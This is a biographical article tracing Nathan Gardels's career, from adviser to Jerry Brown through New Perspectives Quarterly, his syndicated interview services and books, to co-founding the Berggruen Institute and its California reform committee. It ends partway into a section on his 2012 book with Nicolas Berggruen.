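# Nathan Gardels's career, from New Perspectives Quarterly to Noema

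## From the California governor's office to New Perspectives Quarterly, 1979 to 1988

Nathan Gardels is an American journalist and the editor-in-chief of Noema, a magazine of philosophy, politics and technology that appears online and in print. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank that Gardels and the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded in 2010, publishes it. Noema runs essays on artificial intelligence, and Gardels has a large say in which arguments about AI reach its readers. He also writes about AI. His author page, Noema Magazine's *Nathan Gardels*, lists a piece from October 2026 offering ten "deep dives" into questions about AI. He trained in politics and urban planning, and spent the decades before Noema editing a political quarterly and a syndicated newspaper service. That earlier work helps explain how he chooses and handles contributors.

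### Adviser to Jerry Brown

Gardels holds degrees from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in theory and comparative politics and in architecture and urban planning. According to the Berggruen Institute's official biography, *Nathan Gardels*, he spent four years as a key adviser on economic affairs to the governor of California, working mainly on public investment, trade, the Pacific Basin and Mexico. The governor was Jerry Brown, a Democrat, who first held the office from 1975 to 1983. The biography places the four years just before 1983, so Gardels probably started around 1979, in his mid-twenties.

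In *Governor Moonbeam Has Landed*, an introduction to a later interview with Brown, Gardels recalled that the Chicago columnist Mike Royko nicknamed the governor "Moonbeam" because he kept talking about the environment, computers and a satellite for the state. Gardels added that for many years he had expected the times to pass Brown by, and that he had been wrong.

After leaving office, Brown founded the Institute for National Strategy, a think tank that worked mostly on foreign policy. Gardels was its executive director from 1983 to 1985. He did policy research at four organisations abroad: the USA-Canada Institute in Moscow, where Soviet specialists studied North America; the People's Institute of Foreign Affairs in Beijing, a channel for China's unofficial diplomacy; the Swedish Institute in Stockholm, a public agency that promotes Sweden abroad; and the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung in Bonn,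 a foundation close to the West German Social Democrats. He also travelled with Brown to meet people they expected to become the next leaders of their countries.

The institute's most lasting product was a newsletter. Little else about the institute is on the public record. An early inventory of Brown's papers lists a separate series for it, but the papers were still largely unprocessed as of 2020, according to the Online Archive of California.

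### From newsletter to quarterly

The fullest account of the newsletter's growth is *A Place for Ideas That Won't Fit on a Bumper Sticker*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times profile that draws on interviews with Gardels and his publisher. The newsletter began in 1983 as a thin publication of the Institute for National Strategy. Gardels told the newspaper that the right dominated public debate under President Ronald Reagan, while liberals had trouble getting their agenda heard. He concluded that liberals should stop repeating old positions and argue directly with the people who were winning.

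A long transition followed, during which Brown was, in Gardels's words, "drifting off to do other things". The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Governor Setting Out Vision of Future* (1987) reported that journalists had tracked Brown down in a seaside city near Tokyo, where he told them he had left Los Angeles the previous August to write a book. Meanwhile Bill Meis, who became managing editor, pushed for a real magazine. Gardels remembered Stanley Sheinbaum, a wealthy friend of liberal causes, as mildly interested.

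Sheinbaum was an economist by training. His 2016 Los Angeles Times obituary traces his fortune to his marriage to Betty Warner, daughter of the film producer Harry Warner, and to investments that doubled it. He had raised money for the legal defence of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and in 1977 Brown had appointed him a regent of the University of California. Two older connections mattered more for the magazine: in 1960 he had joined the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Santa Barbara think tank, as a research economist, and he had helped free the Greek economist Andreas Papandreou after a military junta imprisoned him in 1967.

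By the 1980s Papandreou was prime minister of Greece, and Gardels and Sheinbaum went to Athens to interview him about NATO. Gardels told the newspaper that, over a beer in Kolonaki Square, Sheinbaum reminisced about the Center's best years, when its founder Robert Maynard Hutchins brought eminent thinkers to a conference table in Santa Barbara. Sheinbaum regretted that nobody did this any more. Gardels replied that their publication already did much the same. It would be "a center without walls", and they would go to the thinkers instead of bringing them to California.

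This is Gardels's own account, which the profile's writer noted he told "rather romantically". Sheinbaum's comments in the same article support its substance, since he too described the quarterly as carrying on the Center's tradition by going out to the thinkers. Another obituary, Stanford Magazine's *Liberal Crusader*, calls Sheinbaum the "founding publisher" of New Perspectives Quarterly (NPQ). That fits the quarterly but not the newsletter, which Brown's institute had published before Sheinbaum was much involved.

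His involvement became financial in May 1987, when he and his wife sold a painting by Willem de Kooning. According to the profile, it sold for $3.3 million and the proceeds were financing the quarterly. The Los Angeles Times' *De Kooning Brings $3.63 Million*, published at the time of the sale, identifies the painting as "Pink Lady" and gives a higher price, which tied the auction record for a living artist. The difference is exactly the ten percent premium that Sotheby's, which held the auction, then charged buyers, so $3.3 million was probably the winning bid and $3.63 million the total the buyer paid.

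This was a very large endowment for a small journal. By late 1987 the newsletter had become a bound quarterly with an attractive layout and sophisticated graphics. A small staff produced it on Apple computers in a bank building in West Los Angeles. Desktop publishing, then new, let them do almost everything except print and bind the copies.

### How an issue came together

The editors treated each issue as a written conversation on one theme among people with a stake in it. They looked for what Gardels called "first sources", meaning the politicians, scholars and activists whose ideas or decisions were under discussion, rather than journalists writing about them. Gardels went to see them, alone or with Sheinbaum. For an issue that touched on trade with Japan, he interviewed Shuichi Kato, a leading interpreter of Japanese culture whom few Americans knew. For a running debate on tradition and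 modernity, he turned to Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese law professor and reformer of Islamic thought who had recently taught at UCLA.

Gardels treated the interview as raw material. He explained that many people with important ideas could not express them well, or could not express them well for Americans. He therefore worked with them to narrow the conversation to a single topic until he had the core of their thinking, then edited the result and sent them the edited version. He did not treat interviews with heads of state as collaborations. He asked people who wrote well for an essay instead. A finished issue combined essays, interviews and adapted discussions with some analysis by the editors.

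At NPQ the subject and the editor made the text together, whereas in ordinary news interviewing a reporter decides what to quote and the subject usually sees it only in print. Readers got a clearer statement of the subject's position than the subject might have given alone. But they could not easily tell how much of that clarity came from the editor, and a subject reviewing the edit could remove an awkward admission. Gardels presented the practice as a service to ideas, and it was reasonable for a journal that wanted each thinker's best case.

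Criticism had to come from elsewhere in the issue, so the editors printed opponents together. In 1985, while the publication was still a newsletter, an issue on politics and culture ran two long interviews side by side, deliberately equal in length, with Mario Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, and Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman who championed tax cuts. The pairing also addressed Gardels's complaint that liberals were talking past the people who led the debate.

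### The fall 1987 issue

The issue that brought NPQ wider notice was about debt. Its title was "the four debts of the apocalypse", and it covered the following:

- the federal deficit, the gap between what the United States government spent and what it collected;
- the country's deficit in trade and in its balance of payments with the rest of the world;
- private debt;
- the debt of Latin American countries.

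Grouping the four subjects let the contributors treat them as one problem, though newspapers usually covered them separately. In his introduction, Gardels warned Americans not to cling to the memory of their postwar preeminence, offered no quick fixes, and predicted that a "day of reckoning must inevitably come". The issue appeared in late September, a few weeks before the American stock market crashed on October 19.

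The editors took advantage of the timing by sending out a special subscription appeal signed by Sheinbaum. NPQ already had a small syndication service, two years before Gardels took on the Global Viewpoint service at the Los Angeles Times Syndicate, and newspapers and magazines reprinted its articles. In the New York Times, columnist Tom Wicker quoted at length from two of them, one by the Japanese economist Masahiro Sakamoto and one by the American writer Walter Russell Mead. Mead told the Los Angeles Times that Harper's would reprint his article in its January issue. He and Wicker both said they got many calls from people asking what NPQ was.

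The issue deserves less credit as a forecast than its timing suggests. Gardels wrote that a reckoning "must inevitably come" but gave no date, so a crash in three weeks or in ten years would have fit. The issue's subject was the build-up of debts, which did not amount to a prediction about share prices. The editors had, however, picked an important question and had articles ready when other publications suddenly needed them. Wicker thought a West Coast journal would need time to find readers in the East, and expected this one to do so if its quality held.

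### Readers and the liberal label

NPQ had a circulation of 7,500 in 1987. Gardels and Sheinbaum wanted a select readership, not a mass one, and set a ceiling of 50,000 subscribers. Gardels said the readers included members of the Soviet Central Committee and of the CIA, the film director Oliver Stone, Cuomo, the French president François Mitterrand, Wicker on the left and David Gergen on the right. The list is an editor's boast that nobody has checked, but it explains the ceiling, because a journal aimed at influential people has little need for a large print run. Sidney Blumenthal, a Washington Post writer who admired the magazine, defended the approach by arguing that ideas usually begin their influence within a very small group.

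The two men also disliked having the magazine called "liberal", though both were liberals and admitted that it had a liberal perspective. They argued that they gave space to every point of view, but were resigned to the label. The Cuomo and Kemp interviews support their claim about giving space to different views, but the magazine's purpose is harder to separate from its editors' politics. Gardels had started the newsletter because liberals were losing the argument, and Sheinbaum described the overall goal of a lifetime's activism as "helping to keep a liberal voice alive". NPQ in these years can fairly be described as a liberal project that took conservative ideas seriously enough to print them at full length.

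### The merger with the Center

In January 1988 NPQ merged with the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, whose decline Sheinbaum had lamented in Athens. UC Santa Barbara Library's *Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions records, 1950-1991, bulk 1961-1987* traces the Center to the Fund for the Republic, which used a $15 million Ford Foundation grant to defend civil liberties during the McCarthy era. Hutchins, a former president of the University of Chicago, grew tired of handing out grants and in 1959 put the remaining money into a residential community of scholars. The scholars met almost daily to discuss papers they had read in advance. Staff recorded the sessions, and the Center Magazine published material from them for paying members across the country.

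The Center never found a secure income, and Hutchins died in 1977. In 1979 its directors gave its assets to the University of California, Santa Barbara, which moved the Center onto its campus. According to UC Santa Barbara Library's *Guide to the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions Collection* (1999), a series of short-term directors failed to revive the Center, and in 1987 a new chancellor, Barbara Uehling, ended the university's support.

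The archivists write of a closure and the Los Angeles Times wrote of a merger, and both words fit. The Center's programme in Santa Barbara stopped, and its records stayed with the university. NPQ gained the Center's name and 8,000 former subscribers to the Center Magazine, more than its own circulation, so the combined list came to at most 15,500 names. A library catalogue record headed *New perspectives quarterly* shows the Center as publisher from winter 1988, and MNLINK's record under the same title lists both the Center Magazine and the institute's newsletter as earlier titles of NPQ. Commercial academic publishers, first Blackwell and then Wiley, were still producing the journal on behalf of the Center decades later.

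### When NPQ began and ended

Sources differ on when NPQ began publishing. The 1987 profile dates its start to 1983. The Berggruen Institute's biography describes Gardels as its editor "since it began publishing in 1985". Several library catalogues, including the French union catalogue Sudoc, list it from 1986.

The volume numbers explain most of the discrepancy in start dates. IxTheo's *New perspectives quarterly*, a record in a German bibliography of theology and religious studies, dates volume 1, number 1 to the winter of 1983–84, when the Institute for National Strategy published it as "New Perspectives". The Center for Research Libraries' *New perspectives quarterly* begins with volume 3, number 2, in the fall of 1986, and describes the journal as a continuation of "New Perspectives". The date in the profile is therefore when the newsletter began, while the 1986 date in the catalogues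 is when the new name began.

No catalogue gives 1985 as the starting year. The German record dates the first volume from 1983 to 1985, which suggests that early issues came out irregularly. Gardels's directorship of the institute also ended in 1985. He may be counting from when the publication became regular or became his main job, but neither biography nor catalogue confirms this.

New Perspectives Quarterly (NPQ) ended with volume 36, number 4, in the fall of 2019, according to both German and American library records. The Berggruen Institute launched Noema a few months later. It is unclear when Gardels stopped editing NPQ. The Democracy & Culture Foundation's speaker biography lists him as editor from 1985 to 2014, the year he became editor of The WorldPost, the institute's first online publication. The Berggruen Institute gives no final year and still describes him as NPQ's editor, which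 must be out of date, while Noema Magazine lists the post among his previous roles. The library records list publishers but not editors, so they don't show who ran NPQ in its last five years.

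## Syndicated interviews and books, 1989 to 2009

In 1989 Gardels also began editing two services for the Los Angeles Times Syndicate, Global Viewpoint and Nobel Laureates Plus. They could reach far more readers than NPQ, which was small by design. He kept editing NPQ as well, so an interview for the Los Angeles quarterly could now also run on the opinion page of a newspaper in Milan or Tokyo.

### Two services for newspapers

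A syndicate acquires an article once and sells the right to print it to many newspapers, often only one in each city or country. Each paper translates the article if needed, cuts it to fit the page and writes its own headline. For a modest fee, a paper that could never have sent a reporter to interview a foreign president can print the interview, and the president reaches readers in several countries within a few days.

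Gardels edited both the journal and the syndicated services, so he could easily move material between them. One meeting could probably yield both a conversation of several thousand words for the quarterly and a shorter version for opinion pages, which usually have room for fewer than a thousand. It is unclear how often he did this.

Global Viewpoint covered politics, economics and world affairs. *All Global Viewpoint*, The Christian Science Monitor's index of the service's pieces, offers a good sample from shortly after this period. One piece urged Iranians to boycott their presidential election. Another, from June 2013, advised President Barack Obama on Chinese President Xi Jinping's nationalism on the day the two met in California. The newspaper also ran pieces featuring Pascal Lamy, then head of the World Trade Organization, who called the usual way of calculating bilateral trade balances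 "economic nonsense". Such contributors were the "first sources" that Gardels had sought for NPQ, and here they commented on the week's news.

Judging by its name, Nobel Laureates Plus sold articles by Nobel laureates and others of similar standing. Gardels knew many laureates. His first collection of NPQ pieces included Czeslaw Milosz, Octavio Paz, Nelson Mandela, Shimon Peres and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, all of whom had won a Nobel Prize by the time it appeared. The two services may have differed more in presentation than in method, since the same editor ran both and a laureate who was also a statesman could have appeared in either.

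In 2000 the Tribune Company of Chicago bought the parent company of the Los Angeles Times, and Tribune's own syndication business absorbed the Syndicate. This seems to have changed little for Gardels, whose biographies list the work as one continuous job for "Los Angeles Times Syndicate/Tribune Media". Global Viewpoint became the Global Viewpoint Network and joined a bigger catalogue. An undated copy of Tribune Content Agency's *Our best-in-class columnists and thought leaders tell you what's on their minds*, a sales page from the business's later years, offers the Network to editors alongside articles from Foreign Affairs and The Diplomat.

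Gardels also had access to important people through the World Economic Forum. He has been a media fellow there since 1986, according to a version of his Berggruen Institute biography on the website of the University of Southern California's Center on Public Diplomacy, where he once sat on the advisory board. The Forum gathers politicians, executives and academics each winter in Davos, Switzerland. An editor would have found many heads of government to interview there, though the biography lists no interviews that came out of a Davos meeting.

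### Isaiah Berlin in Portofino

One interview from these years has an unusually complete publishing history. Gardels (1991) interviewed Isaiah Berlin for *Two Concepts of Nationalism* in Portofino, Italy, at the end of the summer of 1991. Berlin, an Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas born in Riga in 1909, had written for decades about nationalism and the conflict between human values. At the time of the interview, Serbs and Croats were at war across the Adriatic, and the Soviet republics were breaking away from Moscow, although the Soviet Union did not formally dissolve until December.

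Gardels opened with a phrase from the writer Harold Isaacs, who had described a "convulsive ingathering" of nations, and asked where nationalism came from. Berlin replied that nationalism had not returned, because "it never died", and that none of the great thinkers of the nineteenth century had foreseen how strong it would become.

Berlin then distinguished aggressive nationalism from a peaceful kind, which he traced to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. Herder believed that people need to belong to a group much as they need food and drink. He thought each people had its own *Volksgeist*, a set of customs and a way of seeing the world, and that no people was superior to another. Gardels replied that Herder's *Volksgeist* "became the Third Reich", and asked what turns a wish for cultural self-determination into aggression.

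Isaiah Berlin told Gardels that humiliation causes nationalism. He compared a wounded people to a bent twig, which lashes back when released. He thought German nationalism had begun in the seventeenth century as a reaction to French condescension, and he called Eastern Europe and the former Soviet empire "one vast, open wound".

Many of Gardels's questions were propositions, and he risked having a polite subject simply accept them. He suggested that the Soviet collapse had finished off the Enlightenment's belief in unity and universal reason, and Berlin agreed. He also suggested that the twentieth century might have been one of cultural pluralism instead of totalitarianism if Herder had prevailed over the French philosophers and Marx. Berlin asked, "How could that have happened?" He argued that universalism had been the doctrine of France, the leading nation of the time, and that the natural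 sciences had taught everyone to look for general laws. The second exchange is more informative because Berlin had something to correct.

Gardels asked Berlin what political structure could accommodate all these peoples and preserve liberty. Berlin listed unresolved cases, including the Basques, Northern Ireland and Quebec. Gardels then compared cultures to planets and asked where the sun was that would keep them from colliding. Berlin replied that a sun could mean cultural imperialism and that Herder's cultures were stars that did not collide, but he admitted that history offered little evidence for such a world. Finally, Gardels proposed human rights and ecological rights as possible shared values. Berlin hoped that people would one day accept a minimum of this kind. "Otherwise we are bound to go under", he said.

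Near the end of the conversation, in the New York Review of Books version, Gardels imagined the world splitting into "a civilization of the soil" and "a civilization of the satellite", with consumer goods and mass entertainment draining rich countries of their passions. Berlin agreed that technology might make cultures more uniform. He said the Americanisation of Europe was already under way and nobody could stop it. The exchange shows that Gardels was thinking about technology's effect on culture in 1991, but he had satellites and television in mind, so it is not good evidence of an early interest in AI.

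### One conversation, three titles

Gardels's interview with Isaiah Berlin first appeared in the fall 1991 issue of NPQ as "The Ingathering Storm of Nationalism". The New York Review of Books printed it on 21 November, with amendments and additions, as "Two Concepts of Nationalism", a title that recalls Berlin's best-known lecture, "Two Concepts of Liberty". The Review published corrections two weeks later. Gardels reprinted the original NPQ text in a 1995 book under a third title, "Return of the Volksgeist".

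Berlin's former Oxford college, Wolfson, has since posted the Review's text with its own small changes. For example, Berlin says in the Review that Russian admirers of Voltaire and Rousseau liked them for standing up to the Church, tradition and "fate", which the Wolfson text replaces with "reactionary tendencies". The changes don't alter Berlin's argument, but they are a reason to name the edition when quoting him from the interview.

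Wolfson's publication history lists the journal, the Review and the book, but no newspaper version, though syndicate clients may have run a shorter one. In this case, the documented route from NPQ to a wider readership was another magazine of ideas.

### At Century's End

*At Century's End: Great Minds Reflect on Our Times* (1995) is a selection of essays and interviews from NPQ's first decade. It has 29 contributors, most of them famous. ALTI Publishing of La Jolla, California, issued it in the United States, and Wolfhound Press published a Dublin edition in 1997.

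Many of them argued about the question Gardels had put to Berlin, whether the world's cultures could share any values. Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, objected to the idea that other countries should suddenly adopt democracy and human rights as Americans defined them. He said that values come from a people's own history, but he expected Europeans, East Asians and Americans to arrive at something close to universal norms within a hundred years. Mandela said there could not be one system for Africa and another for the rest of the world. The political scientist Samuel Huntington saw Muslim and Confucian countries drawing together in opposition to Western liberalism. The French philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy warned that ethnic hatred could produce more Bosnias in Europe.

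Others were more hopeful about cultures mixing. The Polish journalist Ryszard Kapuscinski thought Los Angeles was an early sign of a new civilisation that many races and nationalities were building together. Solzhenitsyn blamed television and the telephone for pulling people out of the natural flow of their lives, and asked them to limit their wants.

Kirkus Reviews (1995), an American trade magazine that reviews books before publication, called the collection "a mixed bag" and "full of interest". Its reviewer admired three pieces: Milosz's essay on the religious imagination after communism, in which he foresaw hopelessness and greedy consumerism; the Pakistani scholar Akbar Ahmed's study of how the media feed Western dislike of Islam; and the Lévy interview. The reviewer was disappointed by the French sociologist Jean Baudrillard, whose claim that America lives in a realm of myths and symbols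 seemed to portray Americans as simple-minded. The reviewer also found Solzhenitsyn's contribution strange, especially its claim that the main cause of modern intellectual disarray is the lack of a calm attitude toward death.

The warmest notice came in the Los Angeles Times' *And I Quote / What Political Books Are Saying* (1996), when the book was in its second printing. The reviewer praised its clear-headedness and ranked it with the best political books of the year so far. The newspaper's syndicate was selling Gardels's services at the time, which is a reason to discount the praise a little. The reviewer's serious criticism was that Gardels had entrusted "nearly all the thinking to men". His preference for heads of government and laureates made this likely, since few women held such positions, but the book also included novelists, scholars and a film director.

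In *Profound conversations of our time*, a reviewer for the British education weekly Tes raised the more basic objection that the subjects were too vast for recorded conversations to handle properly. The reviewer also thought that the contributors described problems better than they solved them, and that the project was very American, because only the United States still spent time and talent on assembling world views. The reviewer dismissed Solzhenitsyn's call for self-denial on the grounds that poor countries need economic growth, but still found the book full of ideas and worth the effort. The objection about format is fair, since Gardels's close editing tends to preserve striking conclusions and lose some of the reasoning behind them.

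### The Changing Global Order and American Idol After Iraq

Blackwell, the academic publisher that also produced NPQ, published Gardels's second collection, *The Changing Global Order*, in September 1997. The bookseller Blackwell's describes it as 44 essays and conversations with world leaders, drawn from both NPQ and Global Viewpoint, which confirms that Gardels treated the journal and the syndicated service as a single stock of material. The book has 298 pages, so the pieces average less than seven pages each, compared with about eleven in *At Century's End*.

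The third book, *American Idol After Iraq: Competing for Hearts and Minds in the Global Media Age* (2009), was an argument rather than an anthology. Gardels wrote it with Mike Medavoy, a Hollywood producer who had co-founded Orion Pictures. They set out its theme in "Hearts, Minds and Hollywood", published in The Nation on 15 April 2009. According to the magazine's summary, American ideals no longer dominated "the global public square", so Americans had to work out how to compete for other people's sympathies. The book's title pairs a television talent contest with a war because the book is about how entertainment and foreign policy together shape the world's view of the United States.

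In Portofino, Gardels had wondered whether mass entertainment would make the rich countries alike, and Berlin had thought the Americanisation of Europe was unstoppable. By 2009, Gardels was starting from the view that American culture faced real competition. The reception of this book and of *The Changing Global Order* is less well documented than that of the first collection.

### Thirty-five million readers

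The Berggruen Institute's biography of Gardels states that the two syndicated services had a worldwide readership of 35 million in 15 languages. Several profiles that organisations have published to introduce him give the figure in almost the same words. None of these sources explains who counted the readers or how.

The author note in The Nation attributes the 35 million readers to "scores of newspapers worldwide", including Die Welt in Germany, El País in Spain, Corriere della Sera in Italy and the Yomiuri Shimbun in Japan. This wording suggests that the figure is the combined audience of the client papers. The Yomiuri alone sold about ten million copies a day at the time, so a few clients of that size would account for much of the total. If so, 35 million is the number of people who might have come across a Global Viewpoint article if every client had printed it on the same day, and far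 fewer must have read any particular interview.

The claim about languages is plausible, because the biographies list foreign newspapers in seven languages, including French and Portuguese, that Gardels has written for. The list includes all four papers named in The Nation, so some of what he "wrote for" them probably reached them through the Syndicate.

The biographies also differ on when this work ended. The University of Southern California's version of the Berggruen Institute text dates his editorship of both services from 1989 to 2010. The institute's page and its text on the ChinaFile website both have him editing them "since 1989". The Democracy & Culture Foundation describes the job as past but gives no dates. Global Viewpoint was still supplying articles in 2013, according to the Christian Science Monitor's index, so it did not close in 2010. Gardels may have handed over the editing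 that year, since he and Nicolas Berggruen founded their institute in 2010.

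## Founding the Berggruen Institute with Nicolas Berggruen, 2010 to 2019

Nicolas Berggruen had far more money than anyone who had backed Gardels before. The son of the art dealer Heinz Berggruen, he was born in Paris in 1961, studied finance at New York University and made most of his fortune in private equity. In the 2000s he sold his homes and moved between luxury hotels by private jet, which earned him the nickname "homeless billionaire". According to The New York Times' *How the 'Homeless Billionaire' Became a Philosopher King* (2022), he found little fulfilment in finance and began studying philosophy and political theory privately with professors from UCLA, where Gardels had also studied.

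### From a lunch to an institute

Gardels and Berggruen met at a Council on Foreign Relations lunch. In *On his Santa Monica mountaintop, a billionaire envisions lofty thoughts on politics* (Los Angeles Times, 2016), Gardels said the lunch was seven years earlier, so about 2009. "My fear was that he was a rich guy looking for vanity projects," he said. The reporter wrote that Gardels instead found someone who wanted to make up for lost time.

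The Berggruen Institute dates its origin to 2010, when Gardels and Berggruen met in California with a group of scholars, business leaders and political veterans. They discussed the strains caused by the global financial crisis, the widespread belief that Western democracies were failing, and how China's rise would affect international cooperation.

Berggruen gave a different account in *The New World of Nicolas Berggruen*, an interview with Worth. He traced the institute to his reading sessions with two UCLA professors, the philosopher Brian Copenhaver and the political theorist Brian Walker, and to his wish to apply what they discussed to the real world, but did not mention Gardels. Both accounts could be true if the reading came first and the wider discussions followed. Gardels had worked for a governor and spent 25 years interviewing heads of government, so he could probably help decide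 whom to invite.

Berggruen and Gardels already shared an interest in China. In *The Fault Lines of Democracy*, they predicted that political ideas would now flow from East to West as well as from West to East. Berggruen's website dates the article to 2021, but the article describes Google's 2010 dispute with Chinese censors as current news.

### Funder and adviser

Berggruen was the chairman and paid for the institute, which at first carried his full name. In April 2016 the Los Angeles Times put its funding at $500 million and reported that he hoped to raise the endowment to $1 billion. That month, The New York Times' *The Billionaire Who's Building a Davos of His Own* reported that a charitable trust registered in Bermuda had funded the institute since 2015, and that Berggruen said the endowment was already $1 billion. The two newspapers may have been counting different funds. Bermuda has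 almost none of the disclosure rules that apply to American nonprofits, so outsiders cannot easily check.

Gardels's working title was senior adviser. *One Donor's Answer to Broken Government* (Powell, 2012), which describes a public panel where Gardels and Berggruen spoke, gives Gardels that title at both the institute and its California committee. He signed an institute article with it in 2014. The institute now also calls him a co-founder, which is consistent with the earlier title because he was there from the start, while Berggruen provided the money.

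Gardels told The New York Times in 2022 that the institute was "more sympathetic to the left than the right" but tried to be "post-ideological". He had similarly resisted the liberal label at NPQ.

### The Think Long Committee

The institute's first big project was the Think Long Committee for California, which Berggruen assembled in 2010 to work on the state's budget crisis and system of government. Its members included two Republican former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Condoleezza Rice; Gray Davis, a Democratic former governor whom voters recalled in 2003; the labour leader Maria Elena Durazo; the philanthropist Eli Broad; and Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google, which hosted some of the meetings.

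Sources disagree about the size of the Think Long Committee for California. Its 2011 report, *A Blueprint to Renew California*, lists 16 members. Some later lists have 15 because one member, the former state treasurer Matt Fong, died that year. The Berggruen Institute's *Think Long California* counts 13 without identifying the members it leaves out. Excluding Fong, Berggruen and Durazo (who abstained on the final recommendations) would give that number, but this is a guess.

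Gardels was not a member of the committee. Berggruen thanked him in the report's preface for "many hours working with the committee, our team and important constituencies", which suggests he was a go-between for the members, the staff and the interest groups whose support they needed. It is unclear which proposals, if any, were his. He had a useful connection to Jerry Brown, his former employer, who had returned as governor in January 2011 and met with the committee.

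Berggruen pledged $20 million to put the committee's ideas before voters. The Bond Buyer's *Billionaire-Led Committee Proposes California Tax Hikes* reported plans for two initiatives on the November 2012 ballot. In California, an initiative lets citizens propose a law or constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures, and the proposal takes effect if voters approve it.

### The 2011 blueprint

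The committee published its blueprint on 21 November 2011, after a year of monthly meetings. It had three main proposals.

The first was to move decisions and money from the state capital to local government. Counties would receive $1.5 billion a year for public safety duties the state was handing them, and cities would get $1 billion to spend as they chose.

The second was a Citizens Council for Government Accountability, with 13 voting members, nine of whom the governor would appoint. It could demand documents and witnesses, publish its opinion of other people's initiatives in the ballot materials, and put its own measures on the ballot without collecting signatures. An ordinary law would need a simple majority of the council and a constitutional amendment two-thirds. Members would serve six-year terms so they could look beyond the next election. Despite the council's name, the committee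 envisioned distinguished residents as members, such as former governors, judges and university presidents.

The third was a new tax system. California taxed the sale of goods but not of most services, and the committee wanted a sales tax of about 5% on all services except health care and education. In return, it would cut the tax on goods from 5% to 4.5%, the corporate tax from 8.84% to 7%, and personal income tax at every level. The package would raise an extra $10 billion a year. After a period of paying down debt, half of the extra money would go to schools and community colleges, a quarter to higher education and the rest to counties and cities.

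The committee argued that taxing services would stabilize the state's revenue as well as increase it. In 1950 sales taxes supplied almost 60% of revenue and personal income tax a little over 10%. By 2011 sales taxes supplied about a quarter and income tax more than half. Much of the income tax came from high earners, whose capital gains and stock options rise and fall with the markets. Revenue jumped 23% in one year during the dot-com boom, and legislators made permanent commitments with the money. Revenue fell 19% when the recession began in 2008, though total personal income in the state was still growing. The committee also thought the existing system unfair, since a customer paid tax on a doughnut in a coffee shop but not on a lawyer's advice.

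### Objections from right and left

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called most of the blueprint "window dressing" for a $10 billion tax increase. It argued that California's real problems were excessive spending and the power of public-sector unions, and that the committee had given pensions three perfunctory paragraphs. It also pointed out that several of the committee's members had held high office while the state's finances deteriorated.

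The complaint about pensions is fair, because the committee cited estimates of up to $500 billion in unfunded pension and health liabilities and then left the matter to others. The charge of "window dressing" is less fair. The committee gave the $10 billion figure in its opening summary, and an appointed council that could put measures on the ballot would have been a major change in how California makes law.

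In *Big Thinking on Tax Reform in California*, a post for the left-leaning think tank Demos, Callahan agreed that income tax was too volatile a source of revenue and thought the plan was on the right track. But he objected that it did too little for the poor. The committee had defended its plan as progressive because the top 5% of earners would still pay 62% of all income tax. Callahan replied that the relevant measure is the share of income each group pays in tax. The existing system was regressive by that measure, since in 2007 the poorest fifth of Californians paid 10.2% of their income in state and local taxes and the richest 1% paid 7.4%.

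City Journal's writer thought the plan would make the tax code even less progressive. According to the committee's own averages, households with incomes under $20,000 would pay $71 more a year, which is at least 0.36% of their income. Those above $1 million would pay $11,478 more, which is at most 1.15% of theirs, and much less for the very rich. Nobody can tell from these figures whose burden would grow faster without knowing the average income in each group.

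### What became of the proposals

The tax measure never reached the 2012 ballot. In a conservative blog post, *"Think Long" Drops $10 Billion Tax Increase Scheme, Masqueraded As "Reform"*, Fleischman quoted the committee's announcement that it would instead support reform measures that other groups had already filed. Governor Brown was meanwhile promoting his own tax initiative. Fleischman noted that by raising rates on high earners, it would increase the dependence on income tax that the committee wanted to reduce.

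Berggruen spent more than $1 million on one of the other measures, Proposition 31, which voters rejected. Among other things, it would have stopped legislators from creating new spending of more than $25 million without saying where the money would come from.

The committee did better in 2014. In *Governer Jerry Brown Passes "Rainy Day Fund" Measure with Think Long Committee's Help*, Gardels claimed two victories. One was Proposition 2, which passed with nearly 70% of the vote and requires the state to save part of its revenue in good years. The other was a law that gives the legislature time to negotiate with an initiative's sponsors once they have a quarter of the required signatures. If the two sides agree, the legislature can pass a law and the sponsors can withdraw their measure.

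Gardels described these as two "pillars" of the blueprint, with tax reform as the third. The blueprint had discussed both, but neither was among its three main proposals, and his list no longer included the citizens' council. A measure to create the rainy-day fund was already scheduled for the 2014 ballot when the blueprint came out, and the committee had asked only for an earlier vote. Gardels wrote in 2014 that the committee "joined with" Brown's campaign for Proposition 2, while the institute later wrote that the committee had worked with Brown to design the fund.

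Kathay Feng, the director of California Common Cause and an outside ally on the initiative law, told The New York Times that she did not recall the institute adding much to the law's policy ideas, though it had helped pay for legal advisers and recruit experts. "I wouldn't say it was deep thinking," she said. Money and well-known names still matter a lot in a California ballot campaign. According to Gardels, negotiations under the initiative law produced the state's minimum wage and digital privacy laws.

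Berggruen admitted to Worth that a group like this was "elitist" and, in the classic sense, undemocratic, but said it had only "the power to suggest". That understates what $20 million can do in a state where it can pay for signatures and advertising.

### The two councils

The institute set up two similar groups for world affairs. In 2016 the 21st Century Council had 51 members, among them Schmidt, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo and Zheng Bijian, an adviser to the Chinese president Xi Jinping. It was meant to influence the agenda of the G-20, the yearly summit of large economies. In November 2015 Berggruen took a group of former prime ministers and other prominent figures to Beijing to meet Xi. The Council for the Future of Europe had 30 members, including former heads of government from Germany, Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland. It formed during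 the euro crisis around the idea that a shared currency needs a common fiscal authority, and that this authority needs a Europe-wide parliamentary system to be legitimate. Both councils often published their recommendations in The WorldPost, which Gardels edited. Their achievements are harder to establish than those in California, where results could be measured in ballots and laws.

### Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century

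The two founders' first book, *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2012), gives the theory behind these projects and has chapters on California, the G-20 and Europe. The "middle way between West and East" in its subtitle refers to a system between American multi-party democracy and China's one-party rule, in which the party promotes officials, at least in principle, on merit.

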